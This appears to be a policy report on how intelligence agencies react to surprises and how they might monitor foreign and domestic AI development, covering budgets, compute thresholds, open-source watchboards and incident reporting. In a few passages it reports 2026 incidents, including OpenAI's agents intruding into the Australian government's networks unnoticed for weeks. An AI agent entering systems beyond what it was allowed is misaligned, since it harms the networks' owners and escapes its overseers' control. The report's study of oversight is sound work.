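In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews about American health and transport policy to explain why officials take up some problems and leave others alone. He argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions usually develop separately, and that policy changes when somebody joins them during a brief opening. A crisis or disaster, which he called a focusing event, can help create that opening, but he thought it seldom did so alone. It usually strengthened a worry people already had.

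His account fits the cases in which collection grew fastest. In each, somebody had prepared a proposal before the crisis. The Air Force had a small detection network running when the first Soviet bomb exploded, and it had signed contracts for a reconnaissance satellite a year before Sputnik. Stoll asked for a clearinghouse for computer security six months before the Morris worm. Senate staff proposed a national centre for computer threats two years before Solar Sunrise. After India's 1974 test and the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the public record shows no comparable project ready to be funded, and the agencies mainly wrote more reports.

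Preparation may not be the whole cause. Officials are more likely to have a project ready on a subject they already care about, and the same concern would make them quicker to pay for it after a shock.

Thomas Birkland defined the term more narrowly in *After Disaster* (1997). For him, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or reveals a danger of greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Scientists and engineers were ready to use each earthquake to argue for better preparation, but there was no equally organised group to do this after hurricanes, and Congress dealt mostly with relief.

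Intelligence incidents often don't meet the last part of Birkland's definition, which requires that policymakers and the public learn of an event at almost the same time. Truman heard about the suspicious radioactivity two weeks before he told the public. The Pentagon kept the 2008 breach of its classified networks secret until 2010, when Cyber Command was already operating. Public alarm was therefore unnecessary when the people who learned of an incident also controlled the response. In 2026 the developers usually learned of incidents first, and officials could not respond until they learned of them too.

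*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, describes a longer-term pattern in which policy on a subject may hardly change for years and then change a great deal in a short time. With James True, they later examined yearly changes in American federal spending since 1947. Most were very small and a few were enormous, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would predict. They attributed this pattern to officials' limited attention, which leads them to ignore evidence that builds up slowly, and to resistance from committees and agencies, which defend existing arrangements until the pressure for change becomes overwhelming.

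The allocation model also produces jumps in funding, but without resistance or error, because a subject gets nothing until its estimated value passes a threshold. Telling the explanations apart requires checking how much the evidence changed when the funding did. The Air Force's satellite program was ordered to slow down in March 1957 and received the highest national priority in February 1958. Resistance explains that jump better than the allocation model does, because Sputnik added little to what Eisenhower knew about Soviet missiles.

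### Money after September 2001

The US government has never published its total intelligence spending for 1999 to 2004, although the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 seem the best place to look for such a jump. The available figures are split between the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA and for work that serves several departments, and the Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations. The table combines figures from the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Budget Data* and the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* (2024), which adjusted the totals for inflation. The 2026 figures come from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* and a companion report, *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. Each fiscal year begins in the previous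 October.

| Fiscal year | National program ($ billion) | Military program ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Total in 2025 dollars ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 26.7 | Not published | – | – |
| 2005 | 39.8 | Not published | – | – |
| 2007 | 43.5 | 20.0 | 63.5 | 92.5 |
| 2010 | 53.1 | 27.0 | 80.1 | 110.5 |
| 2015 | 50.3 | 16.5 | 66.8 | 86.0 |
| 2020 | 62.7 | 23.1 | 85.8 | 102.4 |
| 2021 | 60.8 | 23.3 | 84.1 | 97.7 |
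| 2022 | 65.7 | 24.1 | 89.8 | 98.3 |
| 2023 | 71.7 | 27.9 | 99.6 | 104.3 |
| 2025 | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 | 101.1 |
| 2026 | 78.1 | 30.9 | 109.0 | – |

The scope of the 1998 starting figure is also uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists describes it as the total for all intelligence, while the Congressional Research Service treats it as the national program alone. If the Federation is right, the national program grew even faster after 1998 than the table shows.

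Estimates of the later growth also disagree. *The Intelligence Posture America Needs in an Age of Great-Power Competition* (Shedd, 2020) argues that the agencies should turn to China and Russia. David Shedd, a former intelligence official, cited an increase of about 110% in total intelligence spending from 2001 to 2012, against 55% for the rest of national defence. Zegart estimated an increase of 49% in real terms from 2001 to 2022. Part of the gap arises because the combined budget was smaller after inflation in 2022 than in 2010, but both estimates also rely on guesses about the 2001 budget.

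The only detailed public breakdown of this money comes from the secret budget request for the 2013 national intelligence program, which the former contractor Edward Snowden gave to The Washington Post. *U.S. Spy Network's Successes, Failures and Objectives Detailed in 'Black Budget' Summary* (Gellman and Miller, 2013) reported that counterterrorism accounted for a third of the $52.6 billion request, or about $17.5 billion, and a quarter of the 107,035 staff. No equivalent figures are public for 2001 or for recent years, so it is not known how much the counterterrorism share had risen by 2013 or how it has changed since.

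Much of the new money was spent on things other than gathering information. The CIA grew from about 17,000 people to 21,575 in a decade, and the extra money helped fund secret prisons, armed drones and a much larger counterterrorism centre. The 2013 budget request included more than $2.6 billion for covert action, compared with $2.3 billion for the CIA's human intelligence operations. Part of the increase paid for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which followed the attacks but were separate decisions.

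Other subjects probably lost attention. Shedd wrote that the rise of counterterrorism downgraded collection on traditional geopolitical subjects and moved limited resources away from secret collection on China and Russia. A chart in the 2013 request shows little progress on biological and chemical weapons. Agencies had set annual goals in at least five categories of collection, but they made headway on no gaps in 2010 and on two in 2011. Those weapons are hard to watch at any level of funding, so the chart is only weak evidence that counterterrorism drew attention away from them.

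Part of the increase was reversed between 2010 and 2015, when the combined budget fell by 22% after inflation. But without adjusting for inflation, the national program's 2015 budget was still nearly twice the 1998 figure. The attacks also turned temporarily funded work into a standing effort. In the years before them, Congress had paid for most of the CIA's work against al-Qaeda through supplemental appropriations, which are extra sums voted after unforeseen events. The Joint Inquiry judged that this made the work hard to plan and sustain, since recruiting agents takes years. The CIA's budget director was less worried, because managers could reasonably expect another supplemental.

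Intelligence budgets can also rise steeply without a sudden shock. A commission on the agencies' future calculated that total spending grew by 125% in real terms from 1980 to 1989, or about 9% a year. That growth came during President Reagan's general military build-up. Intelligence has taken a fairly steady share of defence spending since 2007, around 11%, so the published totals may reflect defence budgets more than surprises.

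Budget totals could easily mislead someone looking for the effects of the 2026 AI incidents. For the 2027 fiscal year the administration requested $132 billion for intelligence, 21% more than Congress had provided for 2026. If Congress agrees, the increase will be the largest yearly rise in the combined totals published since 2007. More than four-fifths of it is in the military program. The request for the national program was public on 21 April 2026, nearly three months before the breach at Hugging Face, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026).

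### Incidents that do not fit

Anyone who starts with famous surprises will find neglect in almost every case. Suppose there are 100 emerging technologies, each with a 5% chance of causing a crisis, and the agencies have enough staff to watch ten of them. About five crises will follow. If the agencies cannot tell which technologies are most dangerous, on average 90% of the crises will involve one that nobody was watching. Investigators would then blame neglect, although the agencies had no better choice available.

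A fair test would also need technologies that agencies neglected without harm, and others that they monitored but that never became a threat. Few studies cover the first kind, but other cases are available for comparison. Some incidents led to little new intelligence funding, and some monitoring produced false alarms.

COVID-19 killed more Americans than all the incidents in the first table combined. In April 2020, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *What Role Does the Intelligence Community Play in a Pandemic?* said the agencies were unlikely to receive a surge of funding like the one after 2001. Its writer, a former case officer, expected Washington to focus on domestic problems and paying for economic relief, and thought the agencies might even lose funding overall.

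The totals support this for the next two budgets. The national program fell by 3% in 2021, or nearly 6% after inflation. The combined budget did not return to its 2020 level, adjusted for inflation, until 2023. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, which is at least as plausible a reason for the increase as the pandemic. Agencies could also give disease more attention without a larger budget. They may have moved existing staff to study it, and Congress later added biosecurity to the duties of ODNI's centre on weapons proliferation.

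The pandemic suggests that a bigger shock does not always bring more intelligence collection. Governments spent enormous sums on COVID-19, but the money went to vaccines, hospitals and household incomes. Health agencies and universities were already providing much of the information that leaders needed. After an incident, governments fund whoever appears able to deal with the problem, and that may not be an intelligence agency.

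In February 2023 the difficulty was too many detections. A Chinese surveillance balloon spent several days crossing the United States before an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. General Glen VanHerck, who commanded North American air defence, said his forces had failed to detect earlier Chinese balloons. Air defence radars normally filter out small, slow objects so that birds and weather do not overwhelm operators. Operators loosened the filters, and between 10 and 12 February fighters shot down three more objects, over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron.

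President Biden said on 16 February that the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. He said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in objects in the sky, and that the adjusted radars were partly responsible for the new sightings. Searchers never recovered the debris, so the public evidence shows only that the objects were probably harmless. Adjusting the radars was still reasonable, since the earlier settings had missed real surveillance balloons. But a weekly chart of detections would have shown an apparent wave of intruders that began when the settings changed. Reports of AI incidents could rise in the same way once developers search their records more carefully.

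American research on psychic spying is a different kind of contrary case, because officials took a remote possibility seriously and were wrong. In 1972 the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated a study of Soviet work on telepathy and other supposed mental powers. The same year the CIA began paying for experiments at the Stanford Research Institute in California on "remote viewing", the claimed ability to describe distant places by thought alone. It did so partly for fear of falling behind the Soviet Union, and the Soviets had the same fear about the United States. Leonid Vasiliev, a physiologist in Leningrad, had promoted his own research by citing French press reports of American telepathy tests aboard the submarine *Nautilus*, though the tests had apparently never taken place.

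The Army and the Defense Intelligence Agency continued the work under a series of code names, the last of which was Star Gate. The effort cost about $20 million in total. In 1995 the CIA asked the American Institutes for Research to evaluate it. The two outside experts disagreed about the laboratory results. Jessica Utts, a statistician, thought the results established that psychic abilities exist. Ray Hyman, a psychologist, accepted that some scores were above chance but not that a psychic ability had caused them. The evaluators found that the viewers' reports were vague and often wrong, and that no agency had used one to guide an operation. The CIA then ended the programme.

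The program cost twenty million dollars over more than twenty years, a tiny part of an intelligence budget. A first look was arguably sensible, because a few experiments were cheap and the Soviet claims would have mattered a great deal if true. The mistake was to continue for two decades without useful results. Supporters in Congress helped keep the program funded, and sponsors of neglected subjects might do the same for a threat that proved imaginary.

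### Patterns that survive

Incidents are less closely linked to bigger budgets than Sputnik and September 2001 suggest. India's first nuclear test, DeepSeek and COVID-19 brought no visible surge in intelligence money, and the steep growth of the 1980s did not follow any single surprise. What officials had ready beforehand better predicts what an incident will produce. The radar operators of 2023 could respond within days because they only had to change a setting, while Corona took almost three years even though it already had contracts and experienced managers.

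Another pattern across quite different subjects is that extra attention often brings false alarms before it brings better judgement. Air Force intelligence overrated the Soviet Union's ability to deliver atomic bombs after the 1949 test. Belief in a missile gap followed Sputnik and lasted until Corona satellite pictures disproved it. After India's explosion in 1974, analysts wrongly predicted a secret weapons programme. The objects shot down in 2023 were probably another example. People who have just missed something have good reason to lower their threshold for alarm, but doing so produces some false alarms.

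Changes tended to last when they created an organisation with its own staff and equipment. AFOAT-1's network, satellite reconnaissance and the military's computer defences all grew for years, while the recommendations made after India's test had had little effect by 1976. How long a programme lasts is a poor measure of its usefulness, though, since the psychic programme continued after several of its sponsors had gone.

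The cases give much less support to the claim that agencies should have foreseen each development. The unexamined photographs in the India case and DeepSeek's public models would have taken little effort to check, and that judgement does not rely on hindsight. But a few more analysts studying Biopreparat before 1979 might have found nothing.

In the AI incidents of 2026, unlike the other cases, most of the evidence was in the developers' own records, which intelligence agencies had little legal power to collect. The closest parallel is computer intrusion, where investigators also needed help from network owners. Those owners were usually victims or bystanders, whereas an AI developer may be reporting on its own mistake.

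## Ways to watch AI development before an incident

AI developers leave signs that outsiders can follow, although the best evidence about a system is in its developer's own records. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need a large building and a lot of electricity. Companies advertise for engineers, publish papers and release models that anyone can test. Their employees know which projects are going well or badly.

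Advanced chips are probably the easiest sign of AI development to follow from the beginning, because only a few companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that intelligence and law enforcement agencies find chips already in use by combining supply-chain records with electricity consumption, public sources and tips from insiders. The paper, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, but its method would also suit ordinary monitoring. A count of chips shows only what an organisation could train. From outside, a data centre training a new model may look the same as one using an old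 model to answer customers' questions.

Job advertisements and papers can reveal intentions much sooner. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese company that makes chips for cars, set up a laboratory in California in 2018 and told applicants that its mission was to build artificial general intelligence. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used such statements and published research to identify about 30 Chinese organisations working towards general AI. Any organisation can state an aim, though, and most of these may never achieve it. A released model is much stronger evidence because outsiders can measure what it does, but by then the developer may have a better one that it hasn't released. Insiders can report on unreleased models, although each may know only part of a project, as most scientists did in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

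### Finding a secret AI project

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, explains why a government's secret project to build advanced AI might be harder to detect than a nuclear programme. AI research has no equivalent of a uranium mine or an enrichment plant. Chips and data centres are its only inputs with much physical presence, and the research needs surprisingly few chips. Scher was studying how countries could enforce an international ban on some AI research. No such ban exists, but an agency looking for a secret project today would face the same difficulty.

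According to a study Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips would provide. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Western agencies missed even Iraq's calutrons, which were part of a far larger project.

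An AI project becomes easier to detect as it grows. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them on far more chips. The project also needs people with rare skills. Scher thinks that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide matter to frontier AI research, and an agency might notice if several stopped publishing at once. In 1973 an American scientist similarly noticed that staff were missing from India's nuclear research centre. Missing researchers will become a less useful clue if AI systems take over the research, as the leading companies intend. A secret project would then need few people besides those who run the chips, and an agency would have fewer people to recruit as agents.

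*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed how often nuclear monitoring had caught violations. The strongest system of each type had no known major failure, but weaker ones had missed a great deal.

| Method | Known record | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of sites that governments declared | Missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria | Negotiators had not designed these inspections to find undeclared sites |
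| The same inspections with the Additional Protocol | Found undeclared nuclear activity in Iran | Iran is the only known case of a country pursuing a weapon under these rules |
| American treaties with Moscow that allowed on-site inspections | The United States accused Russia of secretly developing one banned missile | There were few known attempts to cheat |
| A worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations | Detected all six of North Korea's known tests | North Korea announced the tests itself |

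Baker doubts that many nuclear programmes have stayed secret, because governments usually build nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige and want others to know about them. That argument is weaker for AI, since a government could use a system for espionage or computer intrusion without ever announcing it. Training a model also produces neither the shock waves of a nuclear test nor the radioactive debris that such a test often releases.

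Baker was cautiously optimistic about verifying rules on AI, but he considered only training runs that use very large numbers of chips. Verifying even those would require inspection methods that did not yet exist. Experts cited in his history say negotiators wrote the early inspection rules without provisions for secret sites partly because they expected national intelligence agencies to find them. The agencies failed to do so in Iraq.

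### An open-source watch

Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University proposed a "watchboard" that would search public sources for signs of Chinese progress on general AI and alert analysts to them. They started with their list of organisations and added conference speakers, scientists at brain-research institutes and people who had written Chinese journal articles. A database linked these people to their employers and papers. The researchers also drew up indicators of progress, a list of potentially dangerous research areas, and Chinese and English keywords. Software would regularly search the database, large collections of scientific papers and the news for the keywords, and people who read Chinese would check the results.

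They tried the method on Xiamen University, which a worldwide survey of general AI programmes had dropped in 2017. Their searches in 2021 found a new AI institute there, a continuing series of papers on general AI, and 93 papers written with the technology company Tencent. The university was clearly still interested in the subject. But the searches measured activity and gave little evidence of ability. A scientist who often writes "general AI" would set off more alerts than one who quietly found a cheaper way to train a model.

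Nuclear weapons programmes have established indicators because analysts know the steps a country must take. No one agrees on the steps to general AI, or even on what it is, and Hannas and colleagues acknowledged that they might have overlooked something important in a provincial laboratory. DeepSeek was founded the year after they published, so an analyst who followed only the organisations on their list would have missed it. Testing new models as they came out would probably have revealed it, but testing can also miss some work. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that leading state-funded institutes in China are also pursuing approaches other than large models, and some of that work may appear in papers years before there is a product to test.

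Closer monitoring could also feed an arms race. Hannas and colleagues argue that accurate data would prevent one, and cite the missile gap as an example of what happens without it. That example only partly supports their argument, because closer attention had helped to start the scare that better pictures ended. The Georgetown researchers chose China partly because work on it was easier to fund. An office that depends on concern about one country has some reason to keep that concern alive. Its managers could reduce this problem by recording the office's predictions and checking each year how many had come true.

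Private and academic observers may do much of this work better than an intelligence agency. In *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, the Special Competitive Studies Project acknowledged that commercial analysts and independent researchers were ahead of the agencies on subjects like Chinese chip production. Outside observers can hire foreign specialists and call an engineer without asking permission. They can also publish, so other experts can correct their mistakes and companies can act on their warnings. The Georgetown team offered to share its data with suitable partners, according to CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*. Hannas and colleagues note that the US government, by contrast, has long refused to give foreign intelligence to private companies, partly because it has no fair way to choose which ones should benefit.

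Outside observers have weaknesses too. A university team may lose its grant, and a commercial firm may stop covering a subject that doesn't interest its clients. Neither can intercept messages or recruit agents. Agencies should probably read and pay for good outside work, and use their own collectors for questions that public sources cannot answer. The Special Competitive Studies Project similarly proposed that the National Intelligence Council keep a library of reliable outside analysis for the president and other officials.

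### An indicator with a threshold

An indicator helps only if someone has decided what to do when it changes. Suppose an agency wants to know which foreign organisations could secretly train a model using 10²⁴ calculations, the limit above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many. If C is the number of calculations, r is a chip's top speed, u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice and t is the time available, the number of chips needed is:

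N = C/(r·u·t)

An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, about 960 chips could finish the work in 30 days, and they would have cost around $30 million in 2025. The agency could therefore set its threshold at 1,000 chips whose location or purpose analysts cannot explain. With cooling, 1,000 chips might use 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a thousand American homes. That is too little to stand out in a city's electricity use, so the agency would have to rely mainly on sales and shipping records.

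Even a good indicator will mostly produce false alarms when secret projects are rare. Suppose analysts check 500 organisations, five of which have a secret project. If the records flag 80% of those five and wrongly flag 5% of the others, there will be four correct alarms and about 25 false ones, so only 14% of the alarms will be correct. If analysts then check the flagged organisations for an unrelated sign with the same error rates, about three of the secret projects and one innocent organisation will remain, and 72% of the remaining alarms will be correct. The response to an alarm should therefore become stronger as more evidence supports it.

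| What analysts find | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| 1,000 unexplained chips | One analyst spends a week looking for an innocent explanation |
| A second sign, such as several researchers who stop publishing | Outside engineers review the evidence, and the agency writes a requirement for secret collection |
| Still no innocent explanation after 30 days | The Director raises the subject's priority and starts a surge |
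| An innocent explanation at any stage | The analyst closes the case and records a false alarm |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true number of secret projects. The calculation also assumes that the two signs are independent, but a start-up hiding from its competitors might show both by buying chips through a middleman and telling its scientists not to publish. The threshold would need regular revision, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power. It would also miss the small experiments that Scher describes. A government that learned the threshold could spread its chip purchases across several buyers, much as India avoided the signs that American satellites had detected in 1995. That is a good reason to keep thresholds secret, but then outside experts couldn't point out that one was badly chosen.

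### Higher priority and a dedicated centre

The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted the incoming Trump administration to place some technological and economic subjects in the top two tiers of intelligence priorities. It also proposed annual net assessments comparing American and foreign abilities in each important technology. President Trump's order of June 2026 has since made foreign AI a priority. Raising a subject's rank costs almost nothing, but it may bring few additional analysts, as happened with terrorism before September 2001. The project's proposal for a national open-source centre is more concrete because it includes at least 100 additional staff.

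An opinion article in The Cipher Brief had gone further and called for a techno-economic intelligence centre. This would make one official responsible for the subject, as nobody was when Clifford Stoll reported his intruder. But the centre would probably also have to follow supply chains, foreign investment and the theft of trade secrets, and a trade dispute with China might occupy its staff for months while nobody examined a new line of research. The centre may also have to take staff from other work. The Special Competitive Studies Project accepts that the agencies cannot use secret collection on everything, and would leave subjects such as migration and climate change mainly to open sources.

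Net assessments need accurate information about both sides. American agencies may know little about the models that American companies are still testing. If analysts compared a secret Chinese model with the best one on sale in the United States, they would underestimate the American lead. Officials might then press American companies to move faster. The Special Competitive Studies Project also wanted the NSA and the CIA to develop ways to disrupt rivals' national security AI. Chinese developers who expected sabotage would have more reason to hide their work.

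### Outside scientists and neglected subjects

The National Academies committee wanted ODNI to appoint a chief technology and innovation officer, with liaison officers who would keep in touch with scientists outside the agencies. Its model was the Office of Naval Research's overseas branch. Many of the branch's staff who deal with foreign laboratories are scientists and engineers, so they can understand what they see and offer something in return. One speaker at the committee's workshops suggested a clearinghouse outside the government, which universities and companies might find easier to deal with.

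The committee expected the new office to need more money, but also described obstacles that money alone would not remove. Intelligence officers often need approval before they contact a university or company, and research teams commonly include foreign citizens, with whom officers have to be careful. The new officer would also not control the agencies' budgets, and so could point out a gap but not make anyone fill it. AI engineers also have commercial interests. An engineer whose employer wants tighter controls on chip exports may overrate a Chinese rival, so an agency should ask people at several companies and universities.

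Kringen suggested cheaper remedies for subjects that rank low. AI as a whole is no longer one of these, but an unfashionable branch of it could be. He proposed regularly surveying the analysts who cover such subjects about how likely it was that some development would suddenly require more people. Agencies could use the answers to prepare for a crisis. Analysts have some reason to exaggerate the importance of their own subjects, so Kringen suggested comparing their answers with those of private risk assessors. Agencies could also check the answers later against events.

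Kringen also questioned whether analysts on low-ranked subjects should work like a smaller version of a high-priority team. Few officials want regular reports from them, so he thought they could spend more time on warning and on planning for a crisis. An analyst covering brain-inspired AI, for example, might write fewer summaries of new papers and work out which result would change her assessment. He favoured using independent "knowledge brokers" to find outside experts. A presidential commission had recommended a non-profit institute for this purpose in 2005, but the government had not set one up when he wrote ten years later.

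### Reports from American developers

The government would learn little from any of these measures about what is happening inside American companies, where the incidents of 2026 began. Congress could require developers to report an incident within a fixed time of discovering it, such as three days. The government would need engineers who could understand the reports, and a definition of "incident" narrow enough to exclude thousands of trivial errors.

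A reporting deadline would have shortened the delays of 2026 but not ended them. Under a three-day rule, the Australian government would have heard of the intrusion by OpenAI's agents 7 to 37 days sooner. It still would have heard at least 35 days after the intrusion, because OpenAI took so long to notice it. To notice intrusions sooner, developers would have to monitor their agents more closely during tests.

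A company might also break the rule, especially if its report could help someone sue it. Several of the 28 measures in Scher's paper could make this harder, although he proposed them for enforcing a research ban. Companies could keep records for inspectors to examine on request, or have several employees from different divisions sign a statement that nothing is missing. Government inspectors could work inside the largest developers, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. These inspectors might hear of a problem within hours, but they would be expensive and would see a company's most valuable secrets.

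Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering are probably the most effective ways to find secret projects. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial violations between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI would have no money to share unless the law penalized companies for hiding incidents, but even without rewards it could protect whistleblowers from being fired.

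Scher's list also includes much more intrusive measures, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers and automatic scanning of everything that users ask AI models. He warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A duty to report incidents carries less of this risk because officials would receive an account of what a system did without needing to read its users' conversations. The risk would be smaller still if a civilian body such as CAISI received the reports and passed on only what the intelligence agencies needed, for example a technical description of an attack that a foreign government might copy.

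### Surge plans written in advance

Even if no agency can watch every line of AI research, it can plan its response to a surprise. A written plan could list engineers who already have security clearances, outside experts who have agreed to help, and staff at the developers who would answer an urgent call. It would also specify what should start the surge, such as the 30-day trigger in the chip example or a report that an American agent had entered a foreign government's network.

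Such a plan takes little work to write but is easy to neglect, and it goes out of date as experts change jobs and contracts expire. Kringen noted that agencies still found it difficult to pay for outside help on low-ranked subjects, so the money would also need approval in advance. He recommended table-top exercises, in which collectors, analysts and decision-makers talk through an imaginary crisis. Agencies often hold these for high-priority subjects but seldom for neglected ones. An exercise on a neglected subject would help analysts learn what policymakers would react to, which Kringen thought was hard to predict. It might also expose confusion over who should respond, as the military's 1997 exercise did for computer attacks.

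Baker recommends that AI treaties start with a limited monitoring system that governments can expand quickly when they have the political will, since each of the strongest nuclear monitoring systems grew out of a weaker one. Intelligence agencies could start the same way, with a few analysts who test new models and already know the developers' engineers.

The hardest part of a plan is probably deciding which other work to stop. Agencies that lose coverage are likely to object, as they did when the NSA tried to move money in 2000. The plan should list the subjects that will lose staff, and the Director should get the agencies to agree to it before a crisis begins.
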